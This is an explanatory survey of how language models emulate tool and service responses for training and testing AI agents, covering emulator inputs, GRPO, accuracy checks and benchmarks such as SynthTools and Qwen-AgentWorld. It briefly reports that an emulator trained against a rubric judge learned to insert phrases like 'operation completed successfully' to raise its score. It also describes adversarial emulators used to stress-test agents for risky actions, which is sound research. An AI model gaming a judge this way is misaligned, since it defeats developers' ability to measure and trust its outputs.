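# Language models that emulate tool and service responses in agent training

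## What does it mean for a language model to stand in for a tool?

A tool emulator is a language model that responds to software requests in place of the software. Developers use emulators mainly to train AI agents, which are language models that act by calling tools, for example to search the web, read a calendar or change a booking. An agent gets good at this by attempting it many thousands of times. Real services are poorly suited to that much practice because they charge fees, they break, and some of their actions can't be undone. So researchers often connect the agent to a second language model, which reads each request and writes a response the service could plausibly have returned.

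The emulator is not connected to real flights, customers or bank accounts, so the agent may learn from responses that no real service would give. Experiments are needed to show whether this training still makes agents better at using real tools, and the answer depends a good deal on how the emulator works.

### A flight booking

A customer might ask an agent to book the cheapest direct flight from Boston to Denver on 14 May and charge it to a card on file. The agent is the language model that chooses each step, which reinforcement learning researchers call the policy. It starts with a set of tool schemas, each of which gives one tool's name, its purpose, the parameters it takes, what it returns and, if the documentation is good, which errors it can produce. *ToolAlpaca* (Tang, Deng and colleagues, 2023), an early project on teaching small models to use tools, gave each tool a name, two levels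 of description, documentation for its functions, and a specification in OpenAPI, a standard format that lists the expected inputs, outputs and error responses.

The agent's first action is a tool call, a structured request with a tool name and arguments, such as `search_direct_flight(origin="BOS", destination="DEN", date="2026-05-14")`. Normally, an airline's server would receive it. In emulated training, a program passes the call and the schema to the second model, which writes a list of two made-up flights with departure times and prices of $189 and $240. The agent picks the cheaper one and calls `book_reservation` with the flight number and a payment ID. The second model writes a confirmation code, and the agent tells the customer that the seat is booked.

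That whole attempt, from first action to final outcome, is called a rollout, and the record of it is called a trajectory. The reward is a number that scores the attempt, often 1 for success and 0 for failure.

*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a case in which an agent requested the details of a user called nina_cho_7712, and the emulating model had no record of her profile. Its reasoning trace included the observations that the example trajectory contained no such call and that plausible data could fill the gaps. The model then produced an email address, a street address in New York, a date of birth, a credit card and a reservation number. Some of these details followed from earlier parts of the exchange, and the model invented the rest in the right format. The agent would have no way to tell which details were invented.

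### What the real tool has and the emulator lacks

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a widely used test of customer-service agents, built the kind of tool that an emulator replaces. Their airline has a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, which the agent can reach only through tool calls. Each tool is a Python function. If the agent submits a payment ID that does not appear in the customer's profile, the function looks for it, fails to find it and returns "Error: payment not found". (A language model does appear in τ-bench, but it plays the customer. The tools are ordinary code.)

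Such a tool computes its response from stored state, meaning the facts that the service keeps between calls. Write $s_t$ for the state before call number $t$, $a_t$ for the call and $o_t$ for the response. The tool is then a function

$$(s_{t+1},\, o_t) = T(s_t, a_t),$$

which returns both a response and an updated state. In τ-bench this function is deterministic: the same call on the same database always has the same result. Real services also depend on things like the clock, which Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, treat as one more input to the function.

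An emulator works from different inputs. It takes instructions $c$ (the schemas, the rules of the job, any data that the developer supplies), the history $h_t$ of earlier calls and responses, and the current call, and it generates text:

$$\hat{o}_t = f_\theta(c, h_t, a_t), \qquad h_t = (a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the hat on $\hat{o}_t$ marks a prediction. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2026) defines a "language world model" in essentially this way, as a conditional text generator that predicts an environment's next observation. A tool emulator is the special case in which the action is a tool call and the observation is the tool's response. The definition covers both prompted emulators, which are general models that emulate a tool on instructions alone, and trained emulators, whose weights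 developers have tuned for the job.

The state $s_t$ has dropped out of the right-hand side. The emulator has to infer it from the history, and the history may not settle it. Liu and colleagues describe the situation with a belief state, the probability of each possible current state given what has happened so far:

$$b_t(s) = \Pr(S_t = s \mid h_t).$$

Suppose nothing in the booking exchange has listed the customer's cards. The history is then consistent with a database in which the payment ID is valid and with one in which it is not. The language model can write a confirmation or an error, and either would look plausible. A better model would not help much, because the missing fact is not in its input.

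This creates two practical problems. First, language models usually sample their output, so the same call can get different responses. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) raises this as a central concern for reinforcement learning, where the agent attempts one task repeatedly and may face a different environment each time. Second, each emulated response becomes part of the history for the next call, but no database keeps the responses consistent. If the emulator confirms a booking at 189 dollars, later responses should show that booking at that price, with one fewer seat available on the plane.

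Developers can give an emulator some of the state that a real tool would keep. *SynthTools* (2025) supplies its emulator with metadata that encodes the current state of the task, and *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the model a structured record of the session to read before it responds. In practice, then, emulators and tools differ in degree, though a language model still has to apply this information correctly.

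### How an agent learns from these responses

Supervised fine-tuning is the simpler of the two common methods. Developers collect trajectories in which an agent did the task well and train a model to reproduce the agent's part, token by token (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Li and colleagues compute the training signal only on the agent's tokens. The model sees the invented flight list as context but isn't trained to reproduce it, so it learns what a competent agent does after reading such a list.

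In reinforcement learning, the agent makes its own attempts, called rollouts. These are scored, and the training algorithm raises the probability of the actions in the better ones. Emulation is harder here than in supervised fine-tuning, where developers can inspect a finished set of trajectories and discard the malformed ones before training starts. During a rollout, the emulator has to respond immediately to whatever the agent tries, including calls that nobody planned for.

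Agent training also needs a reward. Yao and colleagues compare the final database with the one correct outcome and check that the agent's messages contain the required information. This check is imperfect, because an agent that issues a refund without asking the customer first can still score 1. A pure emulator has no database to compare. Li and colleagues had the model that emulated the environment, OpenAI's o4-mini, also read the finished trajectory and award 1 or 0. In *CM2*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) had a judge model answer a checklist of weighted yes-or-no questions, because they considered binary decisions steadier than open-ended scores.

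Many of these projects use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. An older method, PPO, trains a separate network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. The agent attempts the same task $G$ times, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of the group. If the rewards are $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

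$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)},$$

the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. In the basic version every token that the agent wrote in attempt $i$ receives this same advantage. A positive value makes those tokens more likely in future and a negative value makes them less likely, within limits that stop any one update from changing the model too far. Supervised fine-tuning, by comparison, gives every token of its demonstrations a weight of 1.

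Suppose the agent attempts the Denver booking eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every numerator is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. *OR Else* (2026) explains that implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero in this case. Because the method scores attempts only relative to each other, a wrong reward on one attempt shifts the mean and standard deviation, and so changes the advantage of all eight.

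### Reasons for using an emulator

Even a fairly modest training run, with 1,000 tasks, 16 attempts at each and five calls per attempt, makes 80,000 tool calls. *ZeroSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) says that training a search agent may take hundreds of thousands of requests, and commercial search engines charge for each one. An emulator uses computing time too, so how much money it saves depends on the size of the model and the price of the service. Providers also limit how many requests a customer may send per minute, which is a problem when hundreds of rollouts run at once. *ParaAgent* (2026) cites privacy risks as another reason not to train on live APIs (application programming interfaces, through which programs call a service).

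Services also change or disappear. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested the APIs behind an existing benchmark and found that only 44.4% of calls still succeeded.

Some actions also have lasting effects. An agent that practises booking flights sixteen times with a live airline buys sixteen tickets. To practise deleting files or sending money, an agent needs an environment where its mistakes do no harm. The most accessible services offer little practice of this kind. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) reports that readily accessible APIs are often simple, read-only tools, while complex services require deployment and authentication.

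A developer can avoid all of these problems without an emulator by writing a private copy of the service, as Yao and colleagues did, but this takes a lot of work. They designed the databases, tools and policies by hand and ran each retail task more than 40 times to find ambiguities, which produced two domains with 28 tools and 165 tasks. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues trained in an emulated environment with more than 5,000 tools. Tang and colleagues started with only a short public description of each tool, and the underlying API did not have to work.

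The labour argument is weaker now than it was in 2023, because language models can now write the private copy themselves. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates systems in which a language model predicts what happens next from systems in which it writes a program that computes what happens next. Only the first kind is an emulator in the sense used here. Another survey, *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), calls the state changes in one such code-and-database system more reliable than purely emulated feedback. For a booking service, which has clear rules and tidy records, generated code looks like the better choice whenever it is available. But a short program seems unlikely to return believable pages for every web search an agent might make.

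The Qwen Team instead justifies emulators by the control they give developers over what the agent encounters, and states outright that cost reduction is not the point. A written instruction can make the emulator return half of a result, so that the agent has to request the rest, or make a batch operation fail partway through. It can also set a search task in a fictional world, so that the agent has to search because it cannot answer from memory. Real services rarely produce such situations, and never on request. Ordinary code can do some of this too. ParaAgent, for example, injects rate-limit errors and network failures through a rule-based component in front of its emulator. With a language model, a developer can add a new difficulty by describing it in a sentence instead of programming it.

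### From 2023 to 2026

In 2023, Tang and colleagues had ChatGPT emulate tools to produce 3,938 example interactions for fine-tuning, and ToolEmu used emulated tools to expose risky behaviour in agents without giving them access to real systems. In 2024, StableToolBench used an emulator as a fallback for a store of recorded responses to keep a benchmark usable. In 2025, emulators began supplying responses during reinforcement learning, first as a search engine in ZeroSearch and then for tools in general in Simia, by Li, Inan and colleagues. Late that year, *GTM* (2025) presented a 1.5-billion-parameter model built specifically to emulate tools, which Zhang and colleagues report covers more than 20,000 of them. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter model generate the tasks, play the user, emulate the tools and judge the results. Also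 in 2026, Qwen-AgentWorld used one model to emulate seven kinds of environment, including terminals, web pages and Android phones. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, combined approaches, drawing training data both from executable environments that a model had written as code and databases and from rollouts against emulated tools.

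## What must an emulator be told to produce a usable response?

An emulator works only from the text in its prompt. That text can include the tool's schema, the rules of the job, the history of earlier calls, a reference trajectory from a similar task, the starting state of the service and, in principle, the tool's source code. Few emulators get all of these, so the model has to make up the details that the missing ones would have specified.

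In the notation of the previous section, the emulator has neither the tool's function $T$ nor the state $s$. But its prompt is compatible with some set $K$ of pairs $(T, s)$, and for a given call $a_t$ each pair leads to one response. The responses that the prompt leaves open are therefore

$$R = \{\, o : (s', o) = T(s, a_t) \ \text{for some}\ (T, s) \in K \,\}.$$

Accurate information removes pairs from $K$, so $R$ can shrink but never grow. Schemas mostly narrow down $T$, while history and stored data narrow down $s$. An emulator that reasons correctly will find the real tool's response if it is the only one left in $R$. If a thousand are left, even a perfect model would have to choose among them and would often choose a different response from the real tool's.

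### ToolEmu's two emulators

ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues released in 2023, set the pattern for much of this work, although it was built to test agents, not train them. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), it used GPT-4 to emulate 311 tools in 36 toolkits and tested agents on 144 cases covering nine types of risk. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues later used the same cases to test 12 models in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025). They list toolkits for bank transfers, patient records, door locks and traffic control, whose real versions would be too risky to give an untested agent.

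The user's request in these cases is harmless but incomplete. In an example from Bonagiri and colleagues, a user asks the agent to give Alice Smith delivery access. If the agent doesn't check which person the user means, it may give access to the wrong one.

ToolEmu's standard emulator writes the response that a service would ordinarily give. Its adversarial emulator also receives the test case's notes on what the request leaves out and which risks and risky actions the case is about. It uses them to create a situation in which a careless agent is likely to do harm. For the Alice Smith request, it could return two contacts with that name. A real address book might contain one Alice Smith or two, so a response with either number is in $R$.

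An emulator with these instructions could also produce situations that would never occur in practice. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* reports that people checked for this by reviewing the failures ToolEmu had identified, and confirmed 68.8% of them as real-world risks. The other 31.2% could have come from unrealistic tool responses or from mistakes by the language model that scored the agents, and the percentage doesn't separate the two. It also covers only the failures ToolEmu flagged, not those it missed.

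That rate may be good enough for a safety test, because a person can read a reported failure and discard it, and emulation took about 15 minutes while a real sandbox (an isolated copy of the software) took about 8 hours. The same rate is a bigger problem in training, because an agent in reinforcement learning has usually learned from a bad response before anyone looks at it.

*SafeAgent* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the adversarial idea to training, but builds the data beforehand. Its emulator, GPT-4o, receives the user's instruction, the toolkits, the history, the current call and the harm that the scenario should lead to. The prompt therefore specifies a purpose as well as facts, and the responses the emulator invents have to serve that purpose. Agent and emulator take turns until a judge model labels one of the agent's actions unsafe, and the exchange up to that point becomes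 a training scenario. Another model then criticises the unsafe action, the agent revises it until the judge accepts it, and the accepted version becomes the fine-tuning example.

### What the schema settles

A schema fixes the form of a response and, for some tools, the content too. One of the tools in *SynthTools* prices stock options with the standard Black–Scholes formula. It takes the share price, the strike price, the time to expiry, the interest rate and the volatility, and it documents six errors, including one for a volatility that isn't positive. For a call option on a share that trades at 100, with a strike price of 100, one year to run, 5% interest, 20% volatility and no dividend, the formula gives 10.45. The tool has no stored state, so the schema and the tool call completely determine the price, and an emulator can get it wrong only by making an arithmetic mistake.

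The schema for a lookup tool such as `get_user_details` can specify that the response contains an email address, a date of birth and a list of payment methods. It can't specify their values for a particular customer, however carefully someone documents the tool.

Schemas often omit behaviour that they could describe. If the documentation doesn't cover what happens when, say, an agent cancels the same order twice, the emulator has to invent a rule. *SynthTools* identifies such gaps as the main source of errors on valid calls. To address this, it tested each tool with 8 to 10 emulated calls and dropped any tool with more than one wrong response, which reduced the collection from 85,447 tools to 73,883. The remaining tools were about as complex as the original set, averaging 5.13 arguments against 5.02. But the number of arguments doesn't measure the quality of documentation, and the filter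 presumably favours clearly documented tools, while agents will also have to use real services with poor documentation.

### Rules, history and a reference conversation

In Li and colleagues' system, Simia, the prompt for the airline and retail tasks contains, along with the schema, the rules of the job, a reference conversation in which an agent handled a task of this kind, the current conversation and the agent's latest message. All of this has to fit in 60,000 tokens. The same prompt also includes instructions for the emulator to play the customer and decide when the conversation is over.

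When the agent calls a tool, the emulator first checks that the call appears between two tags and contains valid JSON, a common text format for structured data. If either check fails, it returns an error message. Otherwise, it looks in the reference conversation for related results and includes them in its response. If it finds none, it generates "reasonable results" (the prompt's wording) based on the call's parameters.

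The only errors this procedure spells out are formatting errors. It has no step for checking whether a customer exists or a payment ID is valid, though the model may check without being told to. A well-formed call with a made-up payment ID therefore goes straight to the stage where the emulator looks for a result or generates one.

Reusing recorded results works best while the agent stays close to the reference conversation. If the reference contains flights from Boston to Denver on 14 May and the agent searches for 15 May, the emulator has to infer from the recorded results whether the same flights run a day later, and at what price. Such departures from the reference will happen often in reinforcement learning, because the agent is supposed to try different things.

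The emulated profile of nina_cho_7712 contains details from several sources. The user ID came from the agent's call to `get_user_details`. The reservation number, T702LM, probably came from reservation details earlier in the exchange, which the emulator's reasoning mentions. The payment method (credit_card_501290) and date of birth (22 March 1990) could have come from there too, since an airline reservation normally records a payment and the passengers' details, but the published reasoning is abridged and doesn't show whether they did. The email address, nina.cho@example.com, looks like the customer's name attached to a placeholder domain, and the street address, 123 Main St in New York, also looks like a placeholder.

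How much an invented detail matters depends on what the agent does next. An invented street address is harmless if the task is to change a seat. An invented date of birth could decide the outcome if the agent has to verify the customer's identity, and the agent will use an invented payment ID in later calls as if it were real.

Giving an emulator the policy that the agent must follow can also make its responses less accurate. A company might forbid refunds on its cheapest tickets, while its refund function refunds any valid ticket because the agent is responsible for enforcing the policy. An emulator with the policy in its prompt may refuse the refund. The agent then gets a correction that the real software would not give, which reduces its incentive to learn the policy.

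Li and colleagues describe their method as working without access to actual testbed data, meaning the stored files and records behind a task. That is true of their prompt for airline and retail tasks, but their prompt for OfficeBench, a set of tasks with documents, spreadsheets, calendars and email, has a slot for testbed data. If the prompt includes a spreadsheet's contents, a request to read one of its cells has only one correct response. The office experiments therefore provide less support for the idea that a model can emulate responses without real data, at least where this slot was filled. The OfficeBench prompt also lists the applications and the format of every action, and it requires the emulator to return a failure immediately if the agent is in the wrong application, uses an unlisted action or omits a parameter.

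### Checking the call before generating a response

*SynthTools* checks each call in two stages. First, ordinary code parses the call and confirms that the tool exists, that the required parameters are present and that each value has the right type. These checks need no judgement, and code performs them the same way every time. A language model then checks whether any parameters conflict with each other and whether the call conflicts with the metadata on the task's current state.

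In one published example, the agent tries to update a patient's insurance information. It supplies two field names, provider and policy number, but only one value, "Blue Cross". Both lists have the right type, so a simple type check would accept the call. The emulator returns an error with status code 400, the standard web code for a bad request, because the lists differ in length. If a call has several faults, the emulator reports only the first one it encounters.

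The emulator generates a response only after a call has passed these checks. If the call is unrelated to the facts recorded in the metadata, the emulator produces realistic data that fits the output format. Otherwise, it has to derive the response from the metadata. For example, when an agent requests a business-class seat, the emulator should issue a ticket or return "no seat available", depending on which seats the metadata shows as free.

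The emulator is still a language model following instructions, and *SynthTools* reports that about 94% of its responses were correct. But it can now return an error because of what is in the data. In the notation above, the metadata rules out every state in which the plane has a different number of free seats.

The metadata must also be written. In *SynthTools*, a language model builds each task one step at a time, and the system updates the recorded state after every successful step. In a task about a returned product, one call puts the returned goods back in stock, and the record for one warehouse goes from zero units of the item to two. These facts are fictional, which is fine for training as long as the emulator and the task use the same ones.

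### The five parts of Qwen-AgentWorld's prompt

*Qwen-AgentWorld* uses one prompt structure for all seven kinds of environment it emulates. The example it gives is for a Linux terminal, where the agent types commands and the model predicts what will appear on the screen.

- The task description assigns the model its role, here a terminal simulator that should match real behaviour as closely as possible.
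- The action space lists what the agent can do and in what format. For a terminal that means keystrokes, and for tool calls it means the tool schemas.
- The initial state describes the environment before the first action. The example gives the operating system (Ubuntu 22.04.3), the installed packages with their version numbers, 41 GB of free disk space, 16 GB of memory and the working directory.
- The demonstrations are pairs of actions and responses, such as a command that downloads a code repository and the progress messages that follow.
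- The simulation instruction sets special conditions for one trajectory.

The initial state and the simulation instruction change from one trajectory to the next. The action space and the demonstrations usually stay the same within a type of environment. General tool use is an exception because every server offers different tools, and including all their definitions takes many tokens. In the project's benchmark, tool-use samples average 59,300 tokens and terminal samples 12,900.

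The initial state rules out many otherwise plausible responses. If the agent types `python3 --version` and the prompt gives no initial state, any recent version number is plausible. The example prompt lists Python 3.10.12, so the response has to be "Python 3.10.12". Similarly, a command to list the files in a directory has only one correct output if the prompt contains the file layout. The emulator can also use the initial state to work out the results of later commands. If the agent deletes one of five listed files, four should remain.

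*Qwen-AgentWorld* describes state as the bottleneck in using an emulator for reinforcement learning, because both the accuracy of the responses and the gains from training shrink when the initial state lacks detail. The wording of the rest of the prompt can't make up for missing detail, because it comes from a template that applies to every terminal and contains nothing about the files on a particular one. The developers refined this wording with a language model that drafted and revised prompts over ten rounds and scored each draft against recordings of real environments. Twelve such runs produced templates of roughly 30 to 1,100 lines.

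For OpenClaw, a platform for agents that handle email, scheduling and files, the developers extracted the installed applications, file layout, account settings and relevant documents from a small set of real sessions. They varied these starting states to produce 4,000 emulated environments, so much of the realism came from recorded data.

The simulation instruction can override the rest of the prompt. In the printed example, it specifies 2 GB of free disk space, although the initial state lists 41 GB. It also requires that when the agent tries to install a large software package, the package downloads normally and the installation then fails for lack of space. The emulator has to stay consistent with the instruction afterwards, so that a later command to show disk usage reports a full disk. For web search, the instruction contains the question that the agent is working on and the correct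 answer, which the emulator, unlike a real search engine, is forbidden to reveal.

### One booking call with three amounts of information

Consider an invented example based on the Denver booking. The agent makes this call with no earlier calls in the history:

`book_reservation(user_id="u_4471", flight="XA212", date="2026-05-14", payment_id="card_88")`

The schema specifies that the tool returns an outcome, a total price, a seat, a confirmation code and the time of booking. It documents two errors, "payment not found" and "no seats available".

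A second version of the prompt adds metadata for flight XA212, which costs $189 on 14 May and has two seats left, and for the customer, whose profile includes card_88.

A third version adds the full database and the source code. In the database, the free seats are 14C and 22A, and the last confirmation number is R10417. The code checks the card, checks for seats, adds a booking fee of $12, assigns the free seat nearest the front, raises the confirmation number by one and records the time.

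| Part of the response | Schema only | Schema and metadata | Schema, full state and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Free: a confirmation or either error | Confirmed, unless the tool has an undocumented rule | Confirmed |
| Total price | Free | Probably $189 | $201 |
| Seat | Free | Free | 14C |
| Confirmation code | Free | Free | R10418 |
| Time of booking | Free | Free | Free, unless the prompt gives the time |

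An emulator given only the schema can't determine whether the booking succeeds. The metadata almost settles that question, but it also makes it easy to get the price wrong. A total of $189 is consistent with everything in the prompt but $12 too low, because the booking fee appears only in the code. If the customer has set a limit of $200, the agent should stop and ask, since the real total is $201. With the emulated response, the agent goes ahead and may receive a reward for doing so.

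Some free fields, such as a confirmation code, can take any value as long as later responses repeat it. *Qwen-AgentWorld* makes a similar distinction when it scores emulated responses. The result of a calculation or the contents of a file that the agent has written must match the real output exactly. Timestamps and process numbers only need the right format and a sensible range. Facts that were there before the agent started, such as the version of an installed program, only need to be plausible. That last rule is reasonable for software versions, but in a booking service these facts include the customer's cards and the number of available seats, so a plausible response could still reverse the outcome of the task.

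A tool's code determines details that schemas and metadata usually omit, such as the order in which the tool runs its checks. If a call contains both an invalid login and a missing parameter, the real tool returns whichever error its code reaches first. When *SynthTools* compared its emulator with tools that run as ordinary programs, most of the disagreements were of this kind.

The prompts of Simia, SynthTools and Qwen-AgentWorld don't include a tool's source code. A developer who has the code and the database can normally run the tool, which is cheaper and more reliable than having a language model work through the code. Emulating a tool from its source code makes sense mainly when the code can't run, for instance because it depends on a service the developer can't reach. Even then, the model has to carry out the computation in text. In one of *Qwen-AgentWorld*'s examples, an agent runs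 a Python script that prepares a dataset. To predict that the script will crash, the emulator has to work out the dimensions of the arrays and estimate that they won't fit in memory.

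## How accurate is a single emulated response?

Published accuracy figures for emulated responses range from 18% to about 99%. Better models and easier tools explain some of that spread, but much of it comes from differences in what researchers counted as an error. An emulated response can be wrong in four ways. The examples below use the Denver booking call, where the prompt lists a fare of $189 and the schema requires the total to be a number.

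| Kind of error | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong format | The total is the text "about two hundred dollars" | The schema |
| Fields that contradict each other | The fare is $189, the fee is $12 and the total is $189 | The response itself |
| Invented fact that a source contradicts | The fare is $240 | The metadata |
| Invented fact that no source settles | The confirmation code is QX7TR2 | Nothing |

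Researchers can score only the first three as errors, because each fails to meet a standard. There is no such standard for the confirmation code, since an emulator without the airline's database could match the real one only by luck. Counting the mismatch as an error would measure how much information the developer supplied rather than how well the model used it. If a tool exists only as a schema, there is no real confirmation code to compare with. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, the survey by Li and colleagues, describes this as a general difficulty with text environments, where an action rarely has a single right outcome.

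An accuracy figure for emulated responses means little unless the reader knows what the checker compared them with. Suppose an emulated search result gives the wrong release year for a film, and nothing in the prompt contradicts it. A researcher who checks the response only against the prompt will miss the error, while one who looks up the year in a film database will count it.

### What automatic comparisons catch

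Format is the easiest thing to check, and emulators seldom get it wrong. *Firefly* (2026) trains agents on a mixture of recorded and emulated responses. Of the 5,270 responses its emulator wrote in JSON, 34 (0.65%) failed to parse. A program can detect every such failure and request a new response, so format errors need not reach the agent. But a response that parses can still contain any of the other three errors.

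*MIRAGE* (2026) shows that a response can have the correct structure but the wrong content. It comes from software testing, where developers often need a stand-in for a service that their program calls. The experiment covered 14 pairs of services and scored both the structure of each response and the values that the calling program would see. Older methods, such as replaying recorded traffic, reproduced some of the structure, but at most 7% of their responses passed the full check. A language model passed 93% of the time when its prompt included the service's source code and 18% when it did not. The same system produced both results, so the lower score reflects how many values depended on the source code and isn't evidence of a weak model.

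Requiring the whole text to match exactly would be too strict. *SynthTools* gives an example in which an agent upgrades a flight to business class. The real tool returns "Price difference paid: 1800", and the emulator returns the same amount in a longer sentence. Exact matching would mark the emulator's response wrong, although the agent learns the same thing from both. Exact matching works better on individual fields with one right value, such as a price or the contents of a file, or on the stored state after a call, which is how EnvSimBench uses it.

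Measures of text similarity allow for different wording. *MCP-Persona* (2026) used two of them to compare simulated tools for Lark, a workplace app, with 50 recorded interactions, half of them failures. It reconstructed the exact starting state of each interaction so that differences would come from the tools, not from missing data. The measures were TF-IDF, which gives more weight to rare words, and METEOR, which aligns the words of two texts. Simulated tools written as code scored about three times as high as the baseline on both, largely because the baseline returned generic error messages where the real server returns specific codes.

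That difference is real, and the similarity scores reflected it. They would be much less useful if a response gave a fare of $198 instead of the real $189, since nearly every word would be the same. *Seer* (2026) compares predicted search results and web pages with the real ones, but explicitly does not treat textual similarity as a measure of factual correctness. Its comparisons are case studies and give no average accuracy.

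### The SynthTools checks

*SynthTools* tested its emulator with four groups of calls: malformed calls, well-formed calls that break one of the tool's rules, valid calls that the metadata has no information about, and valid calls whose result the metadata determines. A program compared 498 responses from the last group with the known results and found 98% correct. People inspected 200 responses from the other three groups and found 94% correct.

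The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing. When the metadata contains nothing relevant to a valid call, an inspector can confirm that the response fits the schema and looks reasonable, but has no correct value to compare it with. The sample is also only 200 responses, so because of sampling error the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 90% to 97%. The paper combines both checks into an accuracy of 97% and labels it manual verification, although a program did more than two thirds of the checking.

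A third check used a firmer standard: real responses from the tools in ACEBench, a tool-use benchmark whose tools run as ordinary programs. The researchers gave their emulator the same starting state as the programs and made about eight calls to each of 20 tools. The emulator matched the program on 151 of 161 calls, again 94%. All ten mismatches came from six of the tools. If those six received about eight calls each, the emulator was right on only about 80% of them. An agent trained on one of these six tools would therefore get much less accurate responses than the 94% average.

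One mismatch involves the order of a tool's checks. The agent sends a message from a user called Eve to a user called Frank. The emulator returns an error because the sender or receiver doesn't exist, while the program returns an error because the inbox is full, with an instruction to ask the user which message to delete. A measure that compared only success and failure would count this as a match, but the agent should check the names after the first error and talk to the user after the second.

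The researchers used a language model as a judge to test more responses than people could inspect, but the published accuracy figures conflict. One appendix table gives an overall accuracy of 94%. The next gives 86.2%, made up of 95.9% on malformed calls, 83.6% on calls that break a rule and 82.5% on valid calls.

The two tables can't describe the same sample. In the first, 57% of tools had no wrong responses in 8 to 10 calls, 32% had one, 7% had two and 3% had three. That is about 0.55 errors per tool, or 6% of calls. An accuracy of 86.2% would require more than twice as many errors. An earlier version of the paper has the first table with the same numbers and gives the sample as 352 tools and 3,324 responses, of which the judge accepted 3,109 (94%). Most likely the 94% is left over from that version and the 86.2% comes from a later test on other tools.

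The 86.2% figure better reflects how accurately the emulator handles newly generated tools, before the filter removes those with poor schemas. Even this figure slightly overstates the language model's accuracy, because ordinary code handles most malformed calls. On calls where the model has to apply a rule or produce a result, it was right about 83% of the time. Most of its mistakes were refusals of valid calls.

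All of these results depend on the judge. The researchers tested it on the 698 responses whose correctness they already knew, and report an accuracy of 99% with no wrong response accepted. These figures are also slightly inconsistent. The paper lists three mistakes in the hand-checked set and six in the other, which leaves 689 correct judgements (98.7%), but it also gives the total as 680 (97.4%). The lower number may be a misprint.

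The larger part of this test was also easy to pass, because about 98% of the 498 automatically checked responses were correct. A judge that accepted every response would have made only about ten mistakes there, compared with the actual judge's six. The smaller part is more demanding because the researchers deliberately included mismatched calls and responses. In one case, the emulator reported success for a call whose start date fell after its end date, and the judge caught the mistake. The judge could find this mistake by comparing the call with the schema, but mistakes that need other information are harder for it to find.

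### Judging with and without the real response

The judge in *SynthTools* receives the schema, the call and the response, but not the metadata. If the metadata lists a flight as full and the emulator confirms a seat on it, the judge cannot detect the contradiction.

Extra information narrows the set $R$ of possible responses for a judge, as it does for an emulator. A judge that reasons perfectly accepts exactly the responses in $R$, so extra information never makes it accept a response it would otherwise have rejected. Pass rates therefore cannot rise as judges receive more information, and the pass rate with only the schema is an upper limit. Real judges make mistakes, so this limit is approximate, but the direction of the effect is clear. A judge with only the schema rewards plausible responses, while one that has the real response can reward fidelity to the tool.

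If the emulator confirms the Denver booking at $189 but omits the $12 fee, a judge with the schema and the metadata accepts the total, because only the real response shows that it is wrong. If the emulator instead returned "payment not found" for a card in the customer's profile, a judge could catch the error from the metadata alone.

*Simulate to Generalize* (2026), which generates training data for agents that call APIs, gave its judge more information than *SynthTools* did, but still no real responses. The judge received the specification, the call and earlier responses, and accepted 96.0% of 26,716 emulated responses. These came from 1,000 trajectories that the researchers had already classed as successful, which probably raised the figure. Most of the calls were also easy because the emulator could respond without considering earlier ones. The judge accepted 88.7% of the responses that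 had to reflect a change made by an earlier call.

Even if 96% of responses are free of mistakes, only about a third of trajectories would be, assuming mistakes are spread evenly and independently, because the trajectories averaged about 27 calls each. The 96% figure also measures only consistency with the specification and the history. A judge without the real response can't detect a wrong price or balance that fits everything else.

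*Qwen-AgentWorld* reports an experiment that rewarded the emulator during training for plausibility, as measured by whether a judge thought its response could have come from a real environment. The emulator hardly improved. The paper attributes this to the judge rejecting good responses, because a judge that has to choose between a real response and an almost identical emulated one is guessing, and that guess determines the reward.

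Scoring against a detailed rubric worked better, but the emulator learned to exploit that too, by inserting phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". These raised its score without making the response more accurate. The developers then required exact matches on content with one right value, and based a tenth of the reward on checks by programs that don't use a language model. Similar exploitation is likely when a team uses a judge to select or train an emulator, because the emulator learns partly to produce what the judge scores highly.

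### AgentWorldBench

*Qwen-AgentWorld* also introduced AgentWorldBench, which compares emulated responses with recorded ones from real environments. Its developers ran five frontier models as agents on tasks from nine existing benchmarks and recorded what the environments returned. At each of 2,170 points selected from these recordings, the emulator receives the real history and the agent's next action and has to predict the response. Since the history is always real, a mistake at one point doesn't affect the next. The recordings from terminals, search engines and other text environments all come from two Claude models, so this part tests emulators on the calls of strong agents, which are less clumsy than those an agent would make early in training.

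The judge, GPT-5.2, is given the real response and scores the emulated one from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. Quality here means including what matters without padding. The final score is the average, rescaled to a maximum of 100, so a score of 58 doesn't mean that 58% of responses were correct.

The scoring rules require exact matches only for content with one right value, so an emulated response can differ on facts that no source settles. For tool calls, live figures may differ from the real ones by a reasonable amount. The response must still be of the same type as the real one, so the judge penalises a success where the tool returned an error, even if the emulator could not have predicted the error from the prompt.

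The table below covers the four text environments and gives the mean over all seven. The two Qwen3.5 models are general models, and each Qwen-AgentWorld model is one of these after further training as an emulator.

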